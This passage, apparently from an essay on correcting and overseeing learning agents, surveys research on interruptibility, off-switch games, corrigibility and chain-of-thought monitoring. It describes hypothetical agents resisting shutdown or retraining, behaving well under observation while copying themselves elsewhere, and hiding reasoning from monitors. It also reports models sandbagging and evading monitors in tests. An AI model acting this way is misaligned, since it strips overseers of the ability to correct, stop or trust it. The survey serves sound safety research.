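Pushing a robot to correct it is too late if it has already dropped the crate. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried to train agents that never did anything their overseer considered unacceptable. They tested this on three Atari games and chose a "catastrophe" for each: moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner.

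For about four and a half hours, one of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, he substituted a safe action and gave the agent a penalty. A network called the Blocker learned to imitate his decisions, then took over for another 12 to 24 hours at normal speed. Unlike the shields described earlier, this method needs no formula or model of the environment, because the Blocker learns the rule from the overseer's interventions.

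In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents caused no catastrophes and still learned to play well. Road Runner was harder because dying at the right moment lets the player repeat the first level, which earns more points than struggling through the second. With an early Blocker, deaths were rare until the agent discovered, after 16 million frames, that it could wait in the top right corner and let the coyote chasing it kill it. The Blocker presumably failed to block this because the scene looked unlike its training examples. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in those examples and retrained the Blocker, which reduced deaths by a factor of 20. The final rate was one death per 10,000 frames, compared with one per 200 without oversight.

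Human labour is the greater obstacle. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

time = time per decision × decisions per attempted catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, the overseer needed a little over four hours (0.8 seconds per decision × 166 decisions per attempt to enter the forbidden area × 120 examples). If the agent had tried only once in 100,000 decisions, as it did later in training, he would have needed 110 days to collect as many examples. Overseeing an agent this way therefore takes much longer when it rarely attempts the forbidden action. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms to discover, the researchers estimate at least a year.

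In all three games, the overseer could also prevent the catastrophe at the last moment. But if the warehouse robot stacks crates badly in the morning and the stack falls in the afternoon, nobody will know which action to block.

### Retraining on the agent's own mistakes

An overseer can also correct the robot after its shift. She may have to, because a robot that only copies her driving gets lost once it leaves the situations she recorded. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe how quickly this gets worse. Let T be the number of decisions in a trip, and ε the chance that the robot copies a decision wrongly in a situation from the recordings. The expected extra cost of copying can be as high as

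T² ε

with each wrong decision costing at most 1. The square arises because a robot can make its first mistake at any of T decisions and then stay lost for the rest of the trip. With 100 decisions and an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the bound is 10. Doubling the length of the trip raises it to 40.

DAgger, the method that Ross and colleagues propose, has the expert correct the agent in the situations it gets itself into:

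1. The expert performs the task, and the agent learns to copy her.
2. The agent performs the task, and the system records every situation it reaches.
3. The expert labels each of these situations with the action she would have taken.
4. The agent retrains on all the labels collected so far, old and new, and the cycle repeats from the second step.

The bound then becomes

u T ε

plus a constant that doesn't grow with the length of the trip. Here ε measures mistakes in the situations the agent actually reaches, and u is the most that one wrong decision can add to the total cost if the expert makes all the decisions after it. If u is 3 and ε is again 1 in 1,000, this part of the bound is 0.3 for 100 decisions and 0.6 for 200.

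This holds only if mistakes are recoverable. After a wrong turn in the warehouse, the overseer could get back on the route within a few decisions, so u is small. If the robot loads a crate onto the wrong lorry and the lorry leaves, even the overseer can't correct the mistake. u can then be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than the one for copying. The agent must also be able to imitate the expert in the new situations and receive enough rounds of correction.

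Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game. An agent that only copied a person's laps didn't improve when given more laps, because they were all alike and never showed how to recover. After 15 rounds of one lap each, the DAgger agent no longer fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program, the copying agent often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching one, so it never showed how to get unstuck.

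### Taking over during training

DAgger requires a person to say how she would have steered at each moment without being in control, which is awkward. In a later variant, HG-DAgger, she watches the robot and takes the controls when she thinks it needs help. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, combined such takeovers with reinforcement learning on real robot arms. Their system, HIL-SERL, begins with 20 to 30 demonstrations and a classifier that recognises a finished job from camera images. The robot then practises, receiving a reward when it finishes the job, and a person corrects it with a 3D mouse. Half of each batch of training data comes from demonstrations and corrections, so the robot keeps learning from them as its own experience accumulates.

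| Task | Training time | HIL-SERL | HG-DAgger | 200 demonstrations, no corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 100% | 29% | 48% |
| Assembling a car dashboard | 2 hours | 100% | 41% | 0% |
| Fitting a timing belt | 6 hours | 100% | 2% | Not reported |

The last column shows reinforcement learning without any takeovers. Nearly all the other tasks took between 1 and 2.5 hours, and HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 trials on each. The imitation methods averaged 49.7% across all tasks. HG-DAgger had about as many corrections to learn from, but it could only imitate them, whereas HIL-SERL could also discover better movements. People corrected the robots less as training went on, and by the end they no longer had to.

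Newer results make these figures look less reliable. *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) presented a method that reached 90% success on five tasks after 18 to 63 minutes of active training. In the same paper, HIL-SERL ran on the same robot and succeeded in at most 16.7% of trials on any task, doing worse than HG-DAgger on all five. Researchers may not tune a rival method as carefully as their own, but a reversal this large suggests that HIL-SERL's success depends heavily on the set-up.

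The methods also differ in what they learn from a takeover. HIL-SERL treats it as extra data about good actions. RLIF gives the agent a negative reward when the takeover begins, so the overseer has to notice trouble but needn't be good at fixing it. ReF-HIL lowers its estimate of how good the actions just before the takeover were, going back up to ten actions, or about one second of movement. If an overseer takes over because the warehouse robot picked up the wrong crate a minute ago, ReF-HIL would mark down the last second of driving rather than the mistaken pickup.

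These systems generally need a person to watch throughout training and decide when to step in, as *UniIntervene++* (2026) points out. It proposes having a second learning agent decide when to step in and make the corrections, with a person as backup. That saves labour, but the second agent has to learn to recognise when the first is going wrong. Other recent systems use corrections to fine-tune vision-language-action models, according to *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026). These models include a language component, so their results are weaker evidence about language-free agents. HIL-SERL's robots received no instructions in words, although their vision network had learned from labelled photographs.

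### What a stop signal refers to

Switching on the red lamp gives the robot much less information than taking over. Suppose the robot picks up a crate, turns into aisle 3 and speeds up, and then the lamp comes on. The lamp doesn't show whether the overseer objects to the crate, the route or the speed.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, by Jeon, Milli and Dragan, treats corrections, comparisons and direct rewards, as well as demonstrations, as choices from a set of options, as Metz and colleagues note. The robot can therefore interpret the lamp with the formula for the noisily rational demonstrator. The options are pressing the switch, which makes the robot stand still, and leaving it alone, which lets the robot carry on. Each option is worth the reward from the behaviour it leads to.

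Suppose the robot initially considers four explanations equally likely: wrong crate, wrong route, wrong speed, or nothing wrong. Stopping is worth 2 points more than carrying on if something is wrong, and 2 points less if nothing is. With β at 1, the overseer presses the switch 88% of the time when something is wrong and 12% of the time when nothing is. After one press, each of the three faults has a probability of about 32%, and "nothing wrong" has 4%. The robot can be fairly sure that it made a mistake, but the three faults are still equally likely.

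The times when she didn't press the switch are more informative. If the crate was wrong, she could have stopped the robot when it picked the crate up or when it entered the aisle. If the route was wrong, she could have stopped it at the aisle. If we count not pressing the switch as a choice at both points, the probability that the speed was wrong rises to 78%. The probability that the route was wrong falls to about 10%, and that the crate was wrong to 1%.

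This depends on what she could see and whether she was paying attention. If she had only just walked in, her earlier silence is not evidence of anything, and a robot that treated it as evidence would slow down and deliver the wrong crate. Metz and colleagues argue that systems should model such circumstances, including what the person knows, how tired she is, and what the interface shows her and lets her do. The robot's list should also include reasons unrelated to its choices, such as a colleague about to cross the aisle.

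It would help if the overseer could also turn down a speed dial or carry the crate back to its shelf, because her choice would show what she objects to. Using the lamp would then be evidence that neither of the other two would have been enough. If she has only the lamp, the robot could continue slowly with the same crate once the lamp is off and see whether she stops it again. Whether a capable agent would interfere with the switch is a separate problem.

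### Where else a correction applies

Even if the robot knows its speed was wrong, it still has to decide where the correction applies. It might slow down in aisle 3, in every aisle, near people, or only with fragile crates.

Losey and colleagues' robot could apply a correction to a second table because distance to a table was one of its features. Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025), in *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, note that methods for learning from corrections, comparisons and demonstrations all assume that the robot already represents the features people care about. If the warehouse robot has features for red surfaces and for distance to the loading dock but none for exits, a push away from a red fire door near the dock can only change how it treats red things or the area around the dock. It may then avoid a red trolley and block a green fire door in the next building.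 This would be a case of goal misgeneralisation, because the robot would seem to have learned the right lesson until it met the trolley or the green door.

HIL-SERL's corrections carried over well within each task. The robots coped when someone moved the circuit board during an insertion or forced their grippers open, partly because they had also practised on their own. But HIL-SERL trained a separate policy and success classifier for each task, so correcting how a robot inserted a memory card did not improve how it assembled a dashboard.

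The Pong Blocker stopped every catastrophe by agents with different learning algorithms, and even by one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden area. The Road Runner Blocker failed with the same agent it had learned from, because that agent moved to an unfamiliar part of the screen. An overseer can therefore reuse a correction more safely on a new agent than in a new situation, at least if the forbidden event looks the same.

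### Whether a correction lasts

Saunders and colleagues also tested what happens if the overseer stops blocking and leaves only the penalty. In Pong, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could gain by entering the forbidden area. The agent learned to avoid the area most of the time, but never stopped entering it altogether.

To find out why, the researchers took the agent that had learned with the Blocker and counted how often it still tried to enter. It tried about 8 times in 100 games when it always took its most probable action and kept learning, but never when they switched learning off. This points to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old lessons as it learns new ones. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a forbidden move drifted between one in a billion and 30%. An agent that obeys a correction stops meeting the situation the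 correction was about, so it gets no more practice there while the rest of its training continues, and it has to break the rule now and then to relearn it.

TAMER's robot also drifted off course when the trainer taught it to go back and forth between a ball and a cylinder, because the lessons about the cylinder damaged what it had learned about the ball.

DAgger and HIL-SERL reduce this risk by storing corrections and repeatedly training on them. Saunders and colleagues put the correction in a separate network that continuously checks the agent. Both approaches would suit the kind of agent Sutton plans, which never stops learning, but its overseers would have to manage the stored corrections for as long as it ran. For example, if builders brick up the fire door and open another one, the robot will keep detouring around a stretch of wall until somebody removes the old corrections.

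A network that trains for a very long time can also lose plasticity, which means it gets worse at learning anything new. An overseer's corrections would then have less and less effect, even if the agent remembered all the earlier ones. HIL-SERL's training lasted at most six hours and the Atari runs about a day, both starting with new policies, so neither shows how well an agent would respond to correction after years of work.

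## Would a capable agent allow itself to be corrected?

The red lamp is useful only if the robot leaves it alone. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it doesn't resist when its overseers stop, change or retrain it.

An agent can fail this test without any instinct for survival. Suppose the warehouse robot has time to deliver ten more crates, but there is a 30% chance that someone will end its shift by switching on the lamp before it delivers any. On average it will deliver seven. Hanging a tarpaulin over the lamp would take half the time it needs to deliver a crate, and would raise the average to 9.5. If the robot gets one point per crate, covering the lamp is a good plan. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes Stuart Russell's version of the argument, that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. It also mentions the opposing view, that an AI would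 resist being switched off only if somebody programmed it to preserve itself.

The robot could come up with the tarpaulin plan in two ways. It might learn by accident, on a day when it left a tall stack in front of the lamp and delivered more than usual. Or it might have a good enough model of the warehouse to work out the plan without having tried it. Some of the remedies below address accidental learning but do much less about planning.

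### Retraining an agent that expects it

Steven Byrnes argues in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that today's way of fixing agents will eventually stop working. Developers watch what an agent does, adjust its reward or training environment, and try again. For example, when an agent in a boat-racing game collected points by spinning in circles, developers could add rewards for passing waypoints on the course.

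Byrnes expects this cycle to keep working for quite a while, but it fails once an agent plans well enough to prepare for the developers' next intervention as it would for any other possible setback. Just as someone who thinks the cafeteria may be closed packs a lunch, an agent that expects retraining could prepare by behaving well under observation while it gathers resources and copies itself elsewhere. He doubts that earlier, clumsier attempts would serve as a warning, because developers would train the agent out of them and conclude that the problem was solved.

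Byrnes thinks continual learning corrects most mistakes, because an agent that acts on a wrong goal gets low reward and its value function changes. The exceptions are actions that can't be undone and situations the agent deliberately avoids. Retraining could be one of those situations. He compares it to an addictive drug that people avoid, although it would feel good, because they judge it by their current values and don't want to become addicted. Some people with alcoholism even take medicine that makes drinking unpleasant. A robot that values crates at the dock could likewise use its current values to give a low score to any plan that ends with its overseers teaching it to value something else.

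Silver and Sutton are more optimistic. They propose an adaptable reward, which they say would often let people correct misalignment gradually, by trial and error, just as people revise the goals they set for each other when they notice somebody exploiting them. They acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment, and that agents acting on their own for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene. But they expect real-world experiments to take time, which may slow any self-improvement.

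Both sides describe much the same cycle, but they disagree about whether an agent with a slightly wrong goal will allow the next correction. Slow progress in the physical world would give overseers more time to notice a problem, unless the agent was hiding it.

Some readers of the essay defended a middle position. One argued that developers can reset a misaligned agent's memory to stop it from learning to defeat its safeguards. Meanwhile, people could use it for useful work, including work on alignment. He thought much of this would also apply to agents that learn continuously, although a reset would erase what they had learned on the job. Another reader expected repairs to work in every case developers tested but later fail in others, so what matters is how capable agents are by then. A third replied that AI companies have a record of not learning from such failures.

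Byrnes also considers rewarding the agent only for what happens within the next hour, which would give it little reason to fight for control of the future. He rejects this because it gives up long-term planning, one of the main attractions of Silver and Sutton's proposal. Silver and Sutton count long-term plans that people can't follow as a benefit, but Byrnes points out that other researchers at DeepMind consider such plans dangerous and have therefore studied MONA, a technique related to the one-hour limit.

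The best evidence against Byrnes comes from coding agents, which are a different kind of system. Liron, the host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, told him in an early 2026 interview that these agents had become startlingly capable but still did their task, stopped, and waited for the next command. Byrnes answered that they get most of their abilities from imitating people, and that he expects a later kind of AI, based on reinforcement learning and planning, to have a very different disposition. If he is right, the behaviour of language models, good or bad, is weak evidence about how a language-free agent would behave.

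### Learning as if nobody will interrupt

Orseau and Armstrong also use a warehouse example in *Safely Interruptible Agents*. A robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and somebody has to shut the robot down and bring it inside, so it earns nothing. A trip outside is therefore worth only 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, even though its overseers care more about the boxes outside. By the same process, a robot that could reach its off switch might learn to disable it.

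Deleting the interrupted trips from the training data can introduce a different bias. If overseers mostly step in when a crate is about to fall, the remaining trips make the route look safer than it is.

Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to have the button temporarily replace the agent's own actions with a fixed routine, such as driving inside and halting. To the learning algorithm, it looks as if the agent decided to do this. What the agent learns from it then depends on the algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each step they move that estimate towards a target:

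Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′)

As before, r is the reward, γ the discount and s′ the next situation. Q-learning uses the best action available in s′, while Sarsa uses the action the agent took there.

Suppose turning into aisle 3 earns nothing itself but leads to a spot where driving on is worth 10 points and halting is worth 2. With γ at 0.9, the Q-learning target for turning into the aisle is 9, whether or not the overseer stops the robot. Sarsa's target is 9 if the robot drives on and 1.8 if she stops it. If she stops it half the time, the average is 5.4. If turning into aisle 4 is worth 7, the Sarsa robot learns to avoid aisle 3 because she often stops it there, while the Q-learning robot keeps using aisle 3.

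Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning eventually learns the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Sarsa does too, after a small change that makes it update its estimate with an action drawn from its own policy instead of the one an interruption forced on it.

These guarantees hold only in the limit of endless practice, and only if the world has a finite number of situations and the agent can always get from any one to any other. The agent also has to keep trying every action. If the button always worked, the agent might never learn what happens after the point where people stop it, so it has to ignore the button occasionally. Under one of the schedules in the paper, with its constant set to 1, the chance of ignoring a press after t steps is 1/log t, which is still about 7% after a million steps. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) points out that the method works only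 if this chance falls slowly enough. Overseers could accept a 7% failure rate in a simulator, but they could hardly accept it in an aisle where a colleague is standing.

*Enter the Matrix* instead proposes connecting the agent to a simulation when somebody presses the button. The agent goes on earning reward in the simulation while the real machine stands still. This can work only as long as the agent doesn't discover that it is in a simulation.

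Orseau and Armstrong extend a weaker version of their result to an idealised agent that learns to act optimally in any deterministic world a computer could simulate. They offer it as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent agent must resist being shut down. No real computer could run this agent, and it doesn't resist because it plans as though its own choices will always be carried out. A planning robot that had instead learned, correctly, that it stands still for an hour whenever the lamp comes on would have a reason to cover the lamp. If an overseer carries the robot indoors, she changes the world as well as the robot's actions, so even Q-learning will learn from the interruption.

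It is also unclear whether the result applies to methods that adjust the policy directly, which many current systems use. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) considers the further problem of several agents that people can interrupt independently. In that setting, a robot that nobody stops may still learn from what happens when people stop its neighbours.

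### Compensating the agent for a shutdown

Armstrong had earlier suggested giving the agent a reward to make up for each interruption. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares and colleagues used this idea to examine utility indifference. The agent has one goal for normal work and another, shutting down, that takes over if somebody presses the button. The designers then add a compensation to the shutdown goal:

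compensation = expected value of working, if nobody presses − expected value of shutting down, if somebody does

If the robot expects 10 points from a full shift and 0 from shutting down, the compensation is 10. It then expects 10 points either way and gains nothing by covering the lamp. If the designers set the compensation at 8, the robot would still have a reason to cover the lamp, and at 12 it would have a reason to switch on the lamp.

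An indifferent agent also has no reason to keep the switch working. If the wire to the lamp ran across a useful shortcut, the robot would cut the wire for one more crate. If it built or trained a helper, it would have no reason to give the helper a working switch. Soares and colleagues wanted a corrigible agent to preserve its shutdown behaviour in anything it builds, but utility indifference doesn't achieve this.

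The compensation also makes the agent plan as though nobody will press the button. Suppose the robot can save time by stacking crates against the fire door in the morning and clearing them in the afternoon. Even if its overseers stop it at noon on nine days out of ten, with the crates still against the door, the compensation cancels whatever the robot would lose on those days, so it chooses the plan that works best when nobody stops it.

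Safe interruptibility has the same weakness. Orseau and Armstrong say that if an interruption is planned, such as an hour every night at 2 a.m., the agent should prepare so that stopping does as little harm as possible. They say this may need a completely different solution.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried to give the agent a positive reason to keep its off switch. Their robot's goal is to do what a person wants, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or tell her what it plans to do and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) models the person as knowing how good the action would be and the robot as having only a probability for each possibility.

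Suppose the robot has found a faster way to stack crates. It estimates a 60% chance that the overseer would value this at +10 and a 40% chance that she would value it at −20, because the stack might block something important.

- If it acts without asking, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it asks a perfect judge, she allows the action only when it is good, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6.
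- If she is wrong one time in five, she allows a good action 80% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time. The expected value is 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 8 = 3.2.

So the robot asks the overseer, even though she makes mistakes. It has a reason to keep the switch because her decision contains information about what she wants. A stop unrelated to the plan's merits would be worthless to the robot. If a faulty lamp stopped it at random half the time, waiting would be worth −1, less than switching off.

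A robot that is certain the action is worth +10 gets 10 by acting and only 8 by asking the fallible judge, so it acts. With this judge, asking is the best choice when the robot's confidence in the action is between 33% and 89%. Above 89%, the robot acts without asking, and below 33%, it switches itself off.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with average μ and spread σ:

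incentive to ask = σ² × (responsiveness of her decision) − |μ| × P(she overrules the robot)

Responsiveness is how much more likely the human is to let the robot go ahead as the true value of the action rises. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and the human's good judgement. The second term is the loss from being overruled, which is larger when the robot expects the decision to matter a lot. Sometimes the robot is right not to ask. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, since nobody would want it to offer the child an off switch.

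In the paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, so designers can't solve the problem by making it as unsure as possible. Extra uncertainty made the robot more willing to ask but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. This is discouraging for a general agent, which has a great many actions available.

### Assistance games in Minecraft

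The off-switch game is a simple case of an assistance game, in which an agent shares a person's goal but has to infer it from what she does while the agent is helping her. The agent can treat a stop signal as evidence about that goal, like her other actions.

Until recently, researchers had solved such games only in very simple settings. *AssistanceZero* (2025) trained an assistant to help people build structures in Minecraft, in a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The method extends AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, with a network that predicts what the person will do and what she wants. The assistant can therefore plan while still unsure what she is building.

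Sixteen people took part in the human study. They could see the target structure, but the assistant couldn't. They first built it alone for practice, then four more times in a varied order: alone, with an assistant trained by imitation, with the AssistanceZero assistant, and with an experienced human player. They weren't told which assistant they had or whether the assistants differed. With the AssistanceZero assistant, they needed significantly fewer actions of their own to finish.

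This is good evidence that an agent can act usefully on a goal nobody has explained to it. But the study measured help with building, so it doesn't show whether the assistant would let someone switch it off when it was confident about the next block.

### When the agent is sure and wrong

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), Ryan Carey argued that the case for deference depends on the agent starting with the right beliefs. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games.) Suppose a programming error has left the warehouse robot with a list of possible goals on which a blocked exit never matters. Under every goal on the list, the new stack is worth +10, so the robot is certain of that value. When the overseer switches on the lamp, the robot can explain this only as a mistake on her part. It acts, expecting 10, rather than waiting,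 which it values at 8, although the stack's true value is −20. Further stop signals can't change its decision, because no goal on its list makes waiting the better choice.

Carey concluded that a shutdown command should work even if much of the system is faulty. Ideally it would depend on one small part that people can check thoroughly, rather than on all of the agent's beliefs about human goals.

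Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection, known as the problem of fully updated deference, applies even without a programming error. As the agent learns more about what people want, it has less to learn from their decisions. Suppose the robot has watched its overseer for years and is now 95% sure that she would approve of the stack. Acting is worth 8.5 and asking her is worth only 7.4 because she makes mistakes, so the robot no longer asks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. In their game, the off switch is the robot's only source of information about the goal. If it had other sources, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it could from them, and then decide for itself.

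One reply is that an agent that has learned what people want is right to stop asking, since asking would only expose it to their mistakes. If it is 95% sure and its estimate is accurate, the overseer is better off on average when it acts without asking. But overseers most need an off switch when the estimate is wrong, and the agent's confidence looks the same whether the estimate is right or wrong.

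Another reply is that people may know facts the agent doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that even an agent with perfect knowledge of a person's goals could choose something she knows to be disastrous. The robot may know exactly how much she cares about the fire door and still not know that an inspector is on the way. If she never made mistakes, asking her would be worth 9.5 even when the robot was 95% confident, compared with 8.5 for acting without asking. How long the robot keeps deferring therefore depends on how its judgement compares with hers, and people are building these agents partly in the hope that the agents will judge better than people do.

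### Training an agent to be neutral about when it stops

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2024), Elliott Thornley and colleagues wanted an agent that tries to do its job well in a run of any given length but has no preference between a short run and a long one.

Suppose a short shift gives the robot time to move four crates and a long one gives it time for ten, and each is equally likely. Covering the lamp guarantees a long shift but means moving one fewer crate. An ordinary agent covers the lamp because a certain nine crates is better than an average of seven. A neutral agent compares only shifts of the same length. Covering the lamp would leave it with three crates instead of four in a short shift, or nine instead of ten in a long one, so it doesn't cover the lamp.

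The researchers trained agents for this in small grid worlds. Agents collected coins, and could delay their own shutdown by stepping on a button.

1. The agent plays the same world many times in a row.
2. In each run, it earns a score for the coins it collects, as a share of the most it could have collected in a run of that length.
3. The more often it has already chosen a run of that length, the smaller the reward for choosing it again.

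The agent does best by varying the length of its runs and collecting as many coins as it can in each. The trained agents chose between short and long runs almost at random and collected coins efficiently in both, whereas agents with an ordinary reward nearly always chose the length that offered more coins.

These worlds were tiny, and the agents were far too simple to plan against anyone. The result shows that a reward can produce this pattern of choices, but not whether a capable agent would keep to it in an unfamiliar place. Neutrality also does not stop the robot from covering the lamp if it loses nothing by doing so, or if the tarpaulin is a convenient place to rest a crate.

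Training an agent to be neutral about shutdown also doesn't make it neutral about retraining, so it might accept being switched off and still resist a new goal. If the overseers want to change the robot's goal halfway through a shift of fixed length, the robot can compare how many crates it would deliver with and without the change, and may prefer to avoid the change.

### What the proposals need instead of language

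None of these methods requires the agent to understand human words. Safe interruptibility changes how the agent learns, while utility indifference and Thornley's method change what it is rewarded for. The overseers need only a switch and, for utility indifference, a definition of "shut down" that a computer can check. That definition needs some care, because a robot could meet a narrow one by standing still while its helpers carry on stacking.

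Assistance games require more, because the agent needs a reasonable set of candidate goals and a model of how people act on them. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that it can't learn all of this from watching people. The designers therefore have to supply some assumptions, and Carey's objection applies to any they get wrong.

The off-switch game also assumes that the robot can tell the person its plan. An agent without language could show her a short preview, like the clips people chose between in the Lunar Lander experiment. A preview of the next minute would show crates being stacked against the fire door, but might not show that they will still be there at noon. The less she understands of the plan, the more often she will misjudge it, and the less reason the robot has to ask her. In the stacking example, if she is wrong more than about 43% of the time, the robot does better to switch itself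 off than to ask. If it is already confident in its plan, it will go ahead without asking her at a much lower error rate.

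## How can overseers tell what the agent is pursuing if it cannot explain itself?

A preview of the warehouse robot's next minute shows where the crates will go but not what the robot is trying to achieve, since two robots with different goals can produce the same preview. Overseers of language models have some help with this problem, because many of these models write out their reasoning before they act. An agent without language produces no such record, and how much its overseers lose depends on how informative language models' written reasoning is.

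### What a chain of thought reveals

A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes while working out an answer or action. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends monitoring this text with an automated system that flags signs of intended misbehaviour. Overseers can then block the action, replace it with a safer one, or investigate it. Models about to exploit a flaw in their reward have written things like "Let's hack". Some models have also revealed in their chain of thought that they were only pretending to have goals their developers would approve of.

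Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why the text is informative. First, models sometimes have to write their reasoning down. While a Transformer produces each piece of text, information passes through its layers in one direction, so a result from a late layer can get back to an early layer only through what the model has written. Any long series of steps therefore has to pass through the text, which serves as working memory. Second, models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. This tendency is less dependable because further training can remove it.

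Neither reason guarantees that people can understand the text. Korbak and colleagues attribute its readability to the earlier training on human writing, which leaves models inclined to use words roughly as people do. A language-free agent also needs working memory to make long plans, but nothing in its training favours storing that memory in a form people can read.

Silver and Sutton think human language is highly unlikely to be the best medium for thought, and they expect a self-taught system to find more efficient ones, perhaps based on symbols or continuous quantities. They concede that moving away from human data and human modes of thinking may make future systems harder to interpret.

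### How much the text leaves out

A chain of thought is faithful if it mentions what influenced the model's answer. Researchers test this by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint.

Chen and colleagues ran this test in 2025. They found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). When reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

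Young repeated the test on 12 models with openly available weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and were not strongly related to model size. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint in 74.8% of cases, almost twice its rate in the earlier study. Young suggests as possible reasons that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that he counted more kinds of statement as an acknowledgement. Classifying the same responses another way gave an overall rate of 82.6%, so these percentages depend heavily on how researchers measure them.

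Models acknowledged a hint most often (79.4%) when it was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, and least often (35.5%) when it was presented as an answer they had given before. This pattern is mildly encouraging for overseers. People who read only the final answer would miss most of these acknowledgements. A rough keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers.

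*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models' reasoning can also be unfaithful on standard benchmarks, without any planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifies it differently each time.

Korbak and colleagues accept that the chain of thought is incomplete but consider it a valuable extra safeguard. They note that most tests of faithfulness use simple questions, which a model may be able to answer without writing anything down. The results may therefore be weak evidence about long, difficult plans, where the model needs the text. Overseers can learn much more from a chain of thought that reveals a harmful plan than from one that looks innocent.

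### Monitoring in 2026

Korbak and colleagues warned that this safeguard could disappear. More reinforcement learning might make a model's written reasoning drift away from readable English, and training a model to produce reasoning that looks acceptable might teach it to leave out reasoning that doesn't. New types of network might not need to write down their reasoning.

In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than earlier models. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation, which describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring,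 it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors during sabotage tasks.

These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. The company found no evidence of reasoning hidden inside ordinary-looking text, and thinks evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also considers Astra better behaved than Sol, partly because Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 coding tasks. But if a monitor relies on the chain of thought, a model could receive fewer flags partly because its text reveals less.

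Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's use of looped Transformers in Astra alarmed several AI safety experts. These networks pass information through the same layers repeatedly before producing each piece of text, so they can do more reasoning without writing it down. The experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. Overseers of a language-free agent would be unable to read its reasoning steps from the start.

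### The coin at the end of the level

Without a chain of thought, overseers can still watch what the agent does, but an agent can behave correctly throughout training while pursuing the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin.

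1. The researchers trained an agent on 100,000 generated levels. It earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else.
2. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. The agent learned to get there reliably.
3. The researchers then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. It still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

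The reward was correct, and the agent had kept all its skill. In every training level, its goal had led to the same behavior as the intended one, just as fifty trips along the yellow line fit two explanations of the overseer's driving, so someone could have watched all 100,000 levels without noticing a problem.

When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels, the agent was much more likely to go for it in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level could then find them anywhere. This remedy is easy to apply if the overseers know what to vary. In a warehouse where the dock was always at the north end, for example, they would have to realise that "north" was a possible goal.

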